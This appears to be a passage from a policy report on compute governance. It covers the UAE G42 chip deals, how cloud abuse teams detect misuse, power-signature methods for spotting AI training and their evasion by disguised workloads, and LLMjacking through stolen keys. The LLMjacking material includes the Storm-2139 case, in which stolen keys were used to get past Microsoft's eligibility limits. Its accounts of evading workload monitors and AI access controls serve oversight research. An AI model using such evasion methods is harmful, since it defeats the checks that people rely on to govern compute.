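| Customer checks, ban on Chinese model training, London arbitration | Microsoft executives described them to Reuters |
| List of security controls and duty to notify BIS | G42 showed documents to CSIS |
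| Limits on surveillance use, audits by defense contractors | Press reports that CSIS cites |
| Who may enter and who may train models under the 2024 license | Unnamed sources told Axios |
| Full agreement and licenses, size of penalties, audit results, G42's tenants | Unpublished |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed security plan would help a thief. But the Commerce Department could publish the rules for screening customers without revealing how the data centers are physically secured. The Middle East Institute, which supports the Gulf deals, wants the government to publish its requirements because companies can't plan around a "vague mandate."

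Visits by researchers help only a little. The CSIS team toured a 21-megawatt data center and found G42's description of its security plausible, but couldn't fully verify it. They thought many of the controls were standard commercial ones, which might not stop a foreign intelligence service. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation, although it didn't fund the research or influence the text. The UAE embassy also sponsored the trip on which the Foundation for American Innovation based its account.

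### Leverage over G42

The strongest evidence for this model is that G42 gave up its Huawei equipment before it received any chips. The US government couldn't have ordered a company in Abu Dhabi to do that, but it could withhold the chips, which G42 wanted more. It could also set conditions for one building and one set of users, such as the reported ban on training models for Chinese customers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that BIS has historically not used license conditions to restrict cloud access, though the reported 2024 Microsoft license seems to be an exception.

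The US government has the most leverage before chips are delivered, because it can't easily take them back from Abu Dhabi. But it can refuse the next shipment, so releasing chips in batches keeps pressure on a buyer that plans to expand. The July 2026 rule weakens this method because exporters can now supply G42 without applying for a license each time. BIS could still take G42 off the list or use its other powers over dangerous end uses, and the April deadline is a natural time to reconsider.

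Politics also affects whether BIS would withhold chips. In explaining the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's investments in the United States and its help during a recent US military operation, as well as its export controls. These may be good reasons to favor an ally, but they have little to do with how well G42 screens its customers. A government that wants investment or military help may hesitate to punish a breach, and a later administration could reverse the policy even if G42 had kept every promise. UAE officials complained to CSIS that constantly changing US requirements made cooperation very difficult.

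The US government also depends on G42 and Microsoft to report much of what happens inside the data centers. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and has promised ongoing monitoring, but Tan cites US government audits that found the agency was already struggling to enforce its rules on hardware. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a formal role for independent overseers. The firm helped design G42's secure environment and could win business from such a role, an interest it discloses. The proposal would still reduce the system's reliance on G42's own reports, as long as G42 didn't pay the overseers.

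### The operator's own customers

Suppose G42 passes every check and then rents 1,000 GPUs to a company registered in Singapore, whose parent is in Shanghai. The chips stay in the right building, the guards admit only approved staff, and a location check finds nothing wrong. Only G42's own customer screening could reveal the Chinese parent. Tan describes a real case in which the Shanghai startup INF Tech remotely used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, which was legal at the time.

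The July 2026 rule requires every "end user" of the chips to be on the approved list. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, warn exporters to check all end users as well as the purchaser. "End user" probably means whoever holds the hardware and excludes tenants, because BIS has long treated someone who rents a computer remotely as receiving no chip. If tenants did count, G42 could rent these chips only to the few organizations on the list, which would defeat much of the purpose of approving a cloud company. The remote-access rule of November 2026 separately requires checks on some tenants' ownership.

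Knowing that OpenAI will use Stargate UAE doesn't identify the people who will use OpenAI's models there. G42 also has a commercial reason to limit its checks. One of its executives told CSIS that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted the United States to apply the same requirements to companies around the world.

### Could a private company get the same deal?

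A large private customer could accept many of the same contract terms. A provider could demand to know the customer's ultimate owners, ban model training for restricted companies, reserve a right to audit, deliver the GPUs in stages and require disputes to be settled in London. A customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars would probably accept some of these terms if it couldn't find a less demanding supplier. When GPUs are plentiful, it might go elsewhere.

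The government's part would be harder to reproduce. G42's chairman could speak for the UAE on security, the Commerce Secretary took a personal interest, and both governments had wider reasons to want an agreement. The Middle East Institute calls the Gulf deals a "plug-and-play" framework, but it means one that other countries could use. A private company in the UAE can now apply to join the approved list without its own diplomatic campaign, but only because the UAE government has already negotiated the country's status.

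A startup renting GPUs inside the United States generally needs no export license, so BIS usually cannot block the rental by denying one. The provider can refuse the contract or switch off the machines, but it loses revenue each time. It is also unlikely to spend months investigating a customer that wants 50 servers.

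## How abuse teams detect malicious use of rented computers

Providers screen customers to check who they are, usually before they have used anything. Abuse teams then watch for malicious conduct, such as sending spam, breaking into other computers or mining cryptocurrency without paying for the computers used. A provider can often recognize this conduct even if it has barely vetted the customer and doesn't know their real name, and can stop it by switching off a machine.

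AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* classify any use that violates the company's service terms or acceptable use policy as abuse. The examples given are copyright violations, intrusion attempts, spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The examples don't include training a large AI model.

Several teams usually share the work. At AWS, a global trust and safety team handles complaints using automated tools and human reviewers. Fraud staff check payments, threat-intelligence analysts track hacking groups across accounts, and lawyers handle requests from police and courts. *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) describes these teams' methods in detail. The report, by NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advises the US president on telecommunications, warns that small and medium-sized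 providers often lack the money and expertise for the tools that large ones use.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can report abuse to AWS, including non-customers. Suppose a hospital's server records thousands of failed logins from one IP address, and the administrator finds that the address belongs to AWS. The administrator fills in a form with the dates, times and time zone, the IP addresses and ports at both ends, and extracts from the logs. (A port is a numbered channel that a particular kind of service uses.) For a phishing site, AWS asks for the exact web address instead.

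AWS then has to work out whose machine it was. According to its *Abuse notice FAQs*, it considers several factors, including which account's IP address was active at the time. The time matters because a customer who switches off a machine often gives up its address, which the provider assigns to somebody else, so a report without a time zone could implicate the wrong company.

AWS next forwards the complaint to the customer. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, AWS may block some of the customer's machines or suspend the account. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, also asks for a response within 24 hours. The customer can fix the problem, dispute the complaint or, in exceptional cases, ask for more time. AWS tells the hospital when it has resolved the case, but not who the customer was.

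This procedure suits an honest customer whose machine someone else has broken into, since that customer may not know about the attack and will want to stop it. But it gives a criminal a warning and a day to move elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* also describes attackers who set up accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. For suspected attackers, a provider can instead block the account first and investigate afterwards, which NSTAC lists among the usual responses.

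Complaints can also be wrong. In a comment under AWS's instructions, a customer objected that the process didn't help with false spam reports that interrupt a business. Another described months of generic answers while staff replaced machines and changed software. US law also gives a provider limited protection if it cuts off a legitimate customer by mistake. NSTAC heard that some companies, especially small ones, avoid looking for abuse on their own networks because finding it could expose them to claims.

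### Signals a provider can find for itself

A complaint arrives only after an outsider has noticed something, so providers also search their own records. A computer used to find victims may contact thousands of addresses in a few minutes, often on the same port, whereas an ordinary web server mostly answers connections that others start. The provider can see this pattern in connection records without reading any messages. Security researchers also scan the internet, so the pattern alone doesn't prove an attack. Some providers also limit spam by blocking the port that mail servers use unless a customer asks for access.

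Providers also check whether rented machines contact servers on lists of known malicious addresses. Mining software usually connects to a server that coordinates many miners, and malware often receives instructions from a "command and control" server. The lists come from earlier investigations, so a new server won't be on them.

Spending and GPU use are another kind of clue. If an account has run two small web servers for a year and then starts GPUs in five regions overnight, a thief may have taken it over, or the company may have started an AI project. Some providers combine such clues into a trust score for each account, much as they score risk at sign-up. CCIA, a trade association whose members include large cloud providers, says leading providers already use "blackbox monitoring," or watching a system from outside without examining its inner workings.

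A provider can also search a virtual machine's memory for pieces of known mining programs. It does this through the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines. Google Cloud offers this scan to customers of its security service as VM Threat Detection. The customer doesn't have to install anything, and malware inside the machine can't easily switch the scan off. But the method requires access to whatever the customer has in memory, and it recognizes only programs that have already been cataloged.

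| Signal | What the provider must see | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Outside complaint | The complaint, and which account held the address | None, since the victim saw the activity |
| Scanning or attack traffic | Addresses, ports, times and volume | Small, because these usually stay visible |
| Contact with known malicious servers | Destination addresses | Small, unless the traffic goes through a relay |
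| Sudden GPU use | Number, type and location of machines | None |
| Billing anomalies | Payments and usage | None |
| Memory or process scan | The contents of the machine's memory | Confidential computing blocks it |

Most of these signals don't depend on content, so encryption does little to protect a spammer or a miner. It matters more when the provider needs to know what a program is for. Providers also can't run this kind of memory scan on bare-metal servers, which don't have the provider's hypervisor, and many large AI customers rent bare metal.

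Even a provider that uses all these signals sees only part of an attack. In an example from NSTAC, a criminal registers a web address with one company, rents a server from a second and emails malware to a victim who uses a third for security. The hosting company may see the criminal's billing details, login address and other rented servers, as well as the victim's address, but usually not the stolen files. The registrar and the security company have other records, so someone has to combine all three companies' records to trace the whole operation.

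### What the published figures count

Some of the most detailed recent statistics come from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. Mechler and Lister (2026) presented the report in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* in March. In 44.5% of the Google Cloud incidents in the report, attackers got in through flaws in software that the customer ran. They used weak or missing credentials in 27.2% and misconfigured settings in 21%. Some attackers were installing cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours after researchers disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

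Google Cloud warns that the data covers a subset of the activity it observed and may not represent all customers. It doesn't give the number of incidents behind the percentages, but the smallest sample that would produce all of them is 81 incidents, or 34 for the first half of 2025. The real samples could be multiples of these numbers, but if they were this small, a handful of cases could noticeably change the results. The report also compares the 44.5% with 2.9% six months earlier, then gives the same 2.9% as the earlier figure for just one type of software flaw, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

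A second set of figures in the same report comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In its cases involving major clouds and online software, attackers exploited identity problems, such as phishing and stolen credentials, 83% of the time and software flaws only 2% of the time. The two sets are consistent because they cover different incidents. Companies generally call Mandiant after a serious intrusion, and 73% of these cases involved data theft. A company that finds a miner on one server would probably just delete it. Only 5% of Mandiant's cases involved hijacking a victim's cloud resources to support other attacks, which is the category closest to what an abuse team looks for.

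Mandiant reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. These figures cover all its investigations, including those that didn't involve the cloud.

These statistics mostly cover customers who were attacked, rather than customers who rented machines to attack others. Microsoft's figure of 1.6 million fake accounts blocked an hour counts only people whom Microsoft stopped before they could use anything. None of these figures shows how many abusive customers a provider missed, how many innocent ones it cut off, or the rate at which providers catch people misusing rented GPUs.

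### Telling training from inference

Spammers behave differently from most customers, but a dangerous AI developer may behave just like an ordinary one. A provider would have to know what kind of AI job a customer is running before it could judge whether the job is harmful. The two main kinds are training, which adjusts a model's weights, and inference, which uses a finished model to produce answers.

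A customer's order can indicate what they plan to do. *Governing Through the Cloud* observes that a customer who rents many chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. The paper also suggests that providers ask customers to declare their workloads and check the declarations against the technical data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a provider can't reliably recognize training by its use of more precise numbers, because developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats.

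Power use is more promising. During inference, data passes through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls as they do. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes power during training dropping from near full toward idle for only seconds at a time, whereas power during inference fluctuates more randomly.

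For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't encountered before. Full retraining was easier to recognize than lighter forms of fine-tuning, which change fewer weights and leave a shorter trace. The software detected the hardest disguised workload between 48% and 88% of the time, and an added rule raised that to at least 98%.

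In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of chip but recorded the work that the operator had declared and flagged anything that didn't resemble it, rather than teaching software what training looks like. This avoids having to guess how someone might hide training, but it requires complete and honest recordings of the declared work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) searches for the rhythm of AI training in simulated readings from a single building-level power meter. It also describes work by Rahman and Tajdari, who used measurements from sensors built into the chips.

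| Study | Data | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one GPU | 97% accuracy across three types of work | One chip, with no test on a cluster |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own sensors | 98.2% accuracy, or 43–87% for the hardest workloads when disguised | Software that the operator controls reads the sensors |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of current from one GPU | At least 99.9% of undeclared training flagged, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | One small model, and recordings the inspector must be able to trust |
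| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power for a whole facility | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate | No measurements from a real facility |

If each GPU in a cloud of 10,000 raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the provider would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. It could respond only when many linked chips raise alarms together, since a large training run uses them all at once. That would probably help a great deal, but experiments on a single GPU can't show how much.

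The studies also address a somewhat different problem, that of an inspector who distrusts the building's owner. A cloud provider often owns the equipment and can meter each server itself. A meter for the whole building wouldn't show which of several hundred customers was training. On a bare-metal server, the customer may control the software that reads the chip's sensors, so the provider would need measurements that don't depend on that software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

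### From type of work to purpose

Even with a perfect classifier based on power readings, a provider could not distinguish a startup adapting a language model to summarize legal documents from a criminal adapting the same model to write phishing emails. Both would show up as eight GPUs doing training. They differ in their training data and in what they do with the model afterwards, which the provider cannot see from power readings.

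If the criminal writes the emails on rented GPUs and sends them through another company, victims will complain to that company, and the GPU provider may never hear about it. But if AI software on a rented machine attacks other computers directly, the provider can detect the scanning just as it would if a person were typing the commands. Existing abuse detection therefore catches AI misuse mainly when the misuse looks like ordinary hacking from the rented machine.

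No large cloud provider appears to have said publicly that it monitors customers for large training runs. CCIA and ten other trade associations told the US Commerce Department in a joint letter that providers don't readily have access to information about customers' AI training practices. Even if a sales team knows about a planned large training run, it may have no reason to tell the abuse team, because training a large model is normally lawful and the customer is valuable.

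### The case for watching conduct instead of checking identity

In December 2022, the White House asked NSTAC to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure. Executives Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the study, according to NSTAC's summary of its May 2023 meeting. The committee approved the recommendations in September 2023 (Blumenfeld, 2023, *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*).

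NSTAC concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce this abuse, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition later cited that conclusion. NSTAC expected skilled attackers to pose as Americans or break into other people's accounts, and some attackers to move to uncooperative providers abroad. It also thought demand for stolen identities might grow. The committee preferred to spread practices that large providers already used, such as limiting new accounts and investigating unusual behavior. It wanted these practices to inform any exemption from the identity rules, and the Commerce Department included this idea in its 2024 proposal.

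The evidence for this conclusion was thin. The committee relied heavily on briefings from officials and companies, and the companies had an interest in avoiding a costly new duty. It saw no rigorous study of the tradeoffs between ways of telling foreign abusers from domestic ones, and it couldn't establish how common the abuse was. One government official had no data on whether identity checks would be useful, while others thought the checks would improve threat monitoring. The committee also acknowledged that sophisticated criminals and state hackers still got past providers' existing defenses, so the alternative it favored also had known failures.

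Its argument is still plausible for hackers, who tend to produce suspicious traffic and may need only a stolen identity to pass a sign-up check. Some of the proposed alternatives also require providers to cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, have been studying a consortium of providers to deter abuse.

The argument is much weaker for a customer that is dangerous because of who it is. A military laboratory under US sanctions could rent 1,000 GPUs through a shell company and train a model for two months, paying on time, attacking nobody and contacting no known malicious server. The provider might recognize the work as training, but hundreds of legitimate customers also train models. Only the shell company's ownership would show that the provider should have refused the contract, and an abuse team normally has no reason to investigate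 who owns a well-behaved customer.

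## Stolen accounts and what identity checks cannot see

A sanctioned laboratory that wants GPUs doesn't need a shell company if it can get into someone else's account. An identity check ties an account to a verified person or company at one moment, usually sign-up. After that, the provider recognizes the customer by a credential, such as a password or a key. Anyone with that credential benefits from the customer's cleared sanctions check, payment history and raised GPU quota.

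The security company Darktrace saw this pattern in attacks during the first half of 2026. Its researchers wrote that in many cases attackers don't have to bypass the controls because they "inherit them through compromised identities" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers*).

### Five ways into someone else's account

The simplest way to take over an account is with a stolen password. Thieves guess it, buy it or trick someone into giving it up. Google Cloud describes callers who posed as employees and persuaded a company's help desk to reset passwords and the second login step meant to protect the accounts.

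Software uses an access key, a long string of characters that lets a program run without a person logging in. Keys for Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models have 52 random characters, so nobody will guess one, but developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish.

A thief can also hijack a session. After a customer logs in, the website gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data showing that the login succeeded. Someone who copies the cookie can skip the login page.

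The last two ways involve a person with legitimate access. An owner can pass every check honestly and then sell the account. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, can use an employer's machines for private purposes or let outsiders in. Google Cloud reports that criminals paid contractors for access to client systems, and the contractors handed over browser records containing session cookies. North Korean workers have also used stolen identities to get hired, so the employer's identity check failed before the cloud provider's became relevant.

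| Type | Does a code sent to the owner's phone stop it? | Who has a reason to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Usually | The owner |
| Leaked access key | No, because programs don't use the login page | The owner |
| Hijacked session | No, because the owner has already entered the code | The owner |
| Account sold by its owner | No, because the seller can pass the code on | Neither party |
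| Insider | No, because the insider has a working login | The employer, if it finds out |

### Mining within ten minutes

On November 2, 2025, Amazon's security systems first detected a campaign against AWS customers, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker had valid credentials with nearly full administrator rights. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* reports that the attacker looked up the accounts' quotas to see how many machines each could start, and had cryptocurrency miners running within 10 minutes of getting in. The attacker then started more machines, including some with GPUs, until the quotas ran out, and changed a setting so that owners had to take an extra step before deleting the machines.

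AWS noticed the logins because they came from an unusual network and location. It says the attacker exploited no flaw in AWS itself. Its report doesn't cover how the credentials leaked or how much the victims owed. Running 20 H200 servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $19,000 a day at the January 2026 price of $39.80 per server per hour, although this attacker mostly targeted older, cheaper chips.

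### Stolen access to AI models

A thief who wants to use an AI model rather than train one doesn't need to rent GPUs, because large clouds sell access to finished models that run on the cloud's own machines. They charge by the amount of text or the number of images. Sysdig, the security firm that coined the term "LLMjacking," defines it as unauthorized use of these hosted models through stolen credentials or badly protected connections. A GPU quota of zero doesn't prevent this, because the customer's account never starts a GPU.

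Microsoft took one such group to court. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make prohibited images, and its investigation found that they were stolen. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group took keys from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and made thousands of harmful images. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys, but *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) says members gathered exposed credentials from public sources.

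Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who built the tools, people who sold access and people who bought it. Many of the images were sexual depictions of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and got a court order that let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

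Microsoft offered the hosted OpenAI service only to customers who met its eligibility criteria. The thieves hadn't met them, but they used keys stolen from customers who had. Microsoft discovered the theft through the images, which it could do because it runs the model and generally stores prompts and results for up to 30 days. A company that only rents out GPUs has no such record. Three of the people Microsoft sued had gained access but, as far as it could tell, had made nothing that broke its rules. Buyers like these would be harder to detect from their content.

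The complaint puts Microsoft's losses only at more than $5,000, the threshold for bringing this kind of claim, so it says almost nothing about the size of the theft. Better figures come from Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), in which Google's threat analysts and Mandiant report losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, summarizes their cases:

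- Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.
- One underground service shifted almost $1 million in costs to a victim while selling unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month.
- In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 requests to a model in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.
- Several victims had never turned on the AI services that appeared on their bills.

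Stolen accounts can let in customers whom providers have already refused or would have to refuse. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that entities in sanctioned countries and people banned by AI companies were buying access from thieves.

### How common is it?

The available figures measure different things. Google Cloud's figure for weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025 to 27.2% in the second. But attacks through software flaws rose sharply over the same period, so the number of credential attacks may not have fallen, only their share. The category also includes accounts that had no password, which attackers could enter without stealing credentials.

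Techzine reports 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026. The security firm Pillar recorded them with honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. The sessions show that people are looking for free AI access, but not how often they find a working account.

| Data | How the source collected it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | Some of the incidents it saw on its own cloud | 27.2% began with weak or missing credentials |
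| Mandiant, second half of 2025 | Investigations of intrusions into major clouds and online software | 31% began with phishing, 21% with stolen credentials and 7% with insiders |
| Google and Mandiant, November 2026 | Investigations involving several cloud and AI providers | Some victims lost over $100,000 in a day |
| Pillar, December 2025 to January 2026 | Decoy AI systems | 972 attack sessions a day |

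As expected, none of the categories in Mandiant's data covers accounts sold by their owners, because a seller wouldn't hire Mandiant to investigate.

The time between a leak and its misuse varies widely. In late 2025 an attacker entered one company's systems with AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022, during a breach at a password-management company. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports an attack that took less than six hours, but that figure covers the theft of the credentials, not their use. AWS's 10 minutes is counted from the attacker's login rather than the leak. These sources don't establish a typical delay or a typical loss. The losses that become public are probably larger than most, because a company with an unexpected $300 charge has little reason to call in investigators.

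### Which defenses help, and who has to set them up

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone code or a small hardware key, and works well against stolen passwords. Hardware keys are safer than codes because they don't respond to a fake login page, while a person can be talked into reading out a code.

If the keys leaked in 2022 had expired after a few hours, they would have been useless long before 2025. AWS recommends temporary credentials for this reason, but old programs often depend on permanent keys, and replacing those keys takes work.

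AWS also restricts some leaked keys automatically. GitHub searches public code for keys and notifies the company that issued them, and AWS can then block a key from starting new machines until the owner replaces it. This block doesn't help if a thief takes the key from a private backup, because GitHub's search doesn't cover it.

Spending alerts limit how long a theft lasts if someone reads them. An alert the next morning would have been too late for the company hit with 500,000 requests in eight hours. Google and Mandiant recommend spending caps and a separate quota for each AI model, which can stop the charges without waiting for someone to act. But a cap can also shut down a company's own product on a busy day.

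A company that never uses GPUs can also leave its GPU quota at zero, so that a thief has to request an increase first. A company that trains models needs that quota, and its account is the kind that a thief looking for GPUs would most want.

The provider builds most of these tools, but the customer has to turn them on. Cloud companies call this division "shared responsibility." The provider secures its buildings, hardware and underlying software, while the customer protects its own passwords, keys and settings. AWS places the 2025 mining campaign in the "customer domain" of this model.

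### Who pays the bill?

By default, the customer pays for a thief's usage, because the provider's records show valid credentials and machines that really ran. Microsoft's customer agreement, quoted in its complaint, makes the customer "responsible for any use of the Products" that breaks the agreement. That seems broad enough to include use by a thief, but a customer could argue that the clause covers only people the customer let in, since the same sentence requires the customer to control end users' access.

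Providers can waive these charges, and have a commercial reason to do so for customers they want to keep. In its complaint, Microsoft counts the value of the services Storm-2139 obtained among its own losses, which suggests that it bore at least some of the cost. Microsoft doesn't say there whether it billed the customers. How often providers waive such charges, and how much of them, is not public.

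This division affects how hard each side tries to prevent theft. The provider usually takes the loss from a stolen card, so it checks cards carefully. When the victim is an established customer who may have to pay, the provider has a weaker financial reason to interrupt a sudden increase in spending, especially since most such increases bring it legitimate revenue.

### Does theft make identity rules pointless?

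*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) argues against that year's US proposal for mandatory identity checks, repeating NSTAC's point that attackers could use a stolen identity or somebody else's account. CCIA adds that checks would do nothing about groups like Volt Typhoon, hackers linked to China who hid their attacks behind other people's routers. It preferred abuse deterrence programs, which look at what an account does.

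CCIA is probably right about a hacker who needs ten machines for an afternoon. Monitoring caught the AWS mining campaign, which even a perfect check on the account's owner would not have stopped. LLMjacking has strengthened the argument since 2024, because thieves now have a market for stolen access among people who would fail an identity check.

A stolen identity and a stolen account give a criminal different opportunities, though CCIA treats them as much the same. A stolen identity opens a new account, which usually comes with little or no GPU quota, while a stolen account may already have a large one. But the account's owner will want it back, so someone who relies on stolen accounts can lose access at any moment and has to keep finding new ones. That is tolerable for mining or generating text, where each piece of work is short, but it is a serious problem for a training run that needs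 the same linked machines for two months.

An identity rule can therefore be useful even though thieves evade it, if it leaves restricted customers with a less reliable source of computing. It would also help somewhat when owners sell their accounts. Complaints from owners won't reveal these sales, but a verified seller has a real name and address, so a regulator or court can penalize that person. Monitoring alone may show that an account has changed hands, but not who sold it.

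### Stealing thousands of GPUs for months

As calculated earlier, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 182 days on AWS's newest chips would take about 7,100 B300 GPUs. At AWS's price for reserved blocks, that would add about $2.4 million a day to the account owner's bill, or $435 million in all. The thief would also have to find 7,100 free GPUs on a fast network, which in a shortage usually means talking to a sales team. The owner or the provider would very likely notice.

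That is an inference from cost and scarcity, however, and there is little direct evidence. None of these incident reports describes anyone training a large model on stolen cloud GPUs. This is consistent with such theft being impractical, but a thief who was never noticed wouldn't appear in an incident report. A large bill also doesn't always bring a quick response. In some LLMjacking cases, charges reached $100,000 before anyone stopped the spending, which is what about 840 H200 GPUs would cost for a day at the January 2026 price.

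Mandiant's figures on how long intruders go undetected are of limited help here. The 2025 median was 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers. Those intruders were trying to avoid notice, which is much easier for someone reading email than for someone running thousands of chips.

Stolen computing time is harder to detect when a company already rents a large cluster at a fixed price. Extra use doesn't raise the company's bill, so it wouldn't trigger a spending alert, and the provider expects the chips to be busy. If an insider at a company with 10,000 H100s diverted 100 of them for 60 days, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. That is only 0.2% of 10²⁶, but more than enough to adapt an existing model. The company would have to notice that 1% of its machines were doing work nobody had assigned, which could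 be difficult if it had servers to spare. Some startups in late 2026 had rented more servers than they could use.

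## How providers enforce acceptable use policies and cut customers off

A provider's right to act against a customer caught misusing its machines comes mainly from the contract. The acceptable use policy (AUP), which is part of that contract, lists forbidden uses and lets the provider suspend or end service.

### What the policies forbid

AWS's current policy (2021) prohibits only six things: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computers and networks, and spam. Google Cloud's policy is similar but more detailed, naming phishing, pyramid schemes and sexual images published without consent.

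CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) is stricter in places. It bars customers from hiding their identity, running Tor exit nodes (machines that relay anonymous internet traffic) or doing anything likely to provoke retaliation against CoreWeave. A news site could break the last rule, read literally, by publishing an accurate story that led hackers to attack CoreWeave's servers.

Microsoft has the most extensive rules on AI. Its *For Online Services* terms, which contain its acceptable use policy, forbid customers from extracting a model's weights or evading "Metaprompts," the instructions that steer its AI services. Customers of those services must also follow a separate code of conduct, and Microsoft may use automated classifiers to find violations. Google Cloud has a separate policy for generative AI, and its terms allow it to log and review a customer's prompts if its safety tools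 flag possible abuse.

These AI clauses mostly concern models that the provider runs. None of the four AUPs limits the size or mentions the dangerous abilities of models that customers train on rented GPUs. Training a model to break into computers would probably violate the general bans on hacking, but the provider would have to know the model's purpose to enforce them. CoreWeave's policy dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, although the company's largest customers probably negotiate their own terms.

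As of February 2025, Microsoft's *For Online Services* allowed customers to mine cryptocurrency with written approval. By October 2026, Microsoft had banned mining. Google Cloud and CoreWeave still allow it with permission, and the AWS policy doesn't mention it.

### How much the wording leaves to the provider

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before suspension | None required beyond notice of the suspension | "Reasonable notice," unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | 24 hours to fix the problem, with broad exceptions | None promised |
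| Test for acting | AWS "reasonably" determines that a ground exists | Violation of the policy | Google becomes aware of a violation, or reasonably believes it must protect its services | CoreWeave's "good faith discretion" |
| Looking at customer data | Only to provide the service or comply with the law | Automated checks on AI services | May review data and applications when investigating | May read any information it reasonably thinks it needs to enforce its terms |

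Despite its 24-hour rule, Google can apparently suspend a customer immediately for any AUP violation. A separate clause allows immediate suspension if the customer breaches any of the listed restrictions, one of which is using the service in violation of the AUP. Google could still choose to give the customer the 24 hours.

AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could be fraudulent" or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. When AWS judges violations, it may consider the customer's willingness to comply and the customer's process for removing forbidden content, so it could treat two customers hosting the same post differently.

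CoreWeave describes its list of forbidden uses as incomplete and reserves the right to act against uses it doesn't list, but it accepts no obligation to investigate or act. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) give it a broad right to read customer information, as shown in the table.

### From a warning to a closed account

The provider's mildest response is to forward the complaint to the customer. A stronger one is to block a single file, server or web address. In an earlier version of its service terms, AWS gave customers two business days to remove prohibited content before it would act. Microsoft promises to suspend service only as far as "reasonably necessary," which should favor disabling one service over closing the account.

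Suspending a whole account stops the customer's work but leaves the contract in place. AWS can keep charging during a suspension.

AWS can terminate a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and the customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its data if it has paid its bills. Customers that AWS terminates for cause aren't guaranteed this retrieval period. AWS can also terminate immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities," which seems to include requests without a court order. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that in September Google gained the right to terminate without the usual 30 days if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach can't be fixed.

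Losing reserved GPUs can be expensive even with a refund. If a customer materially violates CoreWeave's terms, CoreWeave can suspend its reserved machines immediately and cancel the order at the end of the month. It refunds the remaining months but charges the on-demand rate for the months already used. Suppose a customer prepaid $12 million for a year, on-demand prices are 50% higher, and CoreWeave cancels after six months. If CoreWeave charges only the difference between the two rates for those six months, the refund falls from $6 million to $3 million.

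None of the four published policies includes an independent appeal or a deadline for reviewing a mistake. Customers can contact support or their account manager, and Google will explain a suspension on request unless the law forbids it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal or forbidden content. It also requires online platforms such as social networks to offer an internal appeal, but that requirement generally doesn't apply to the cloud providers that host them.

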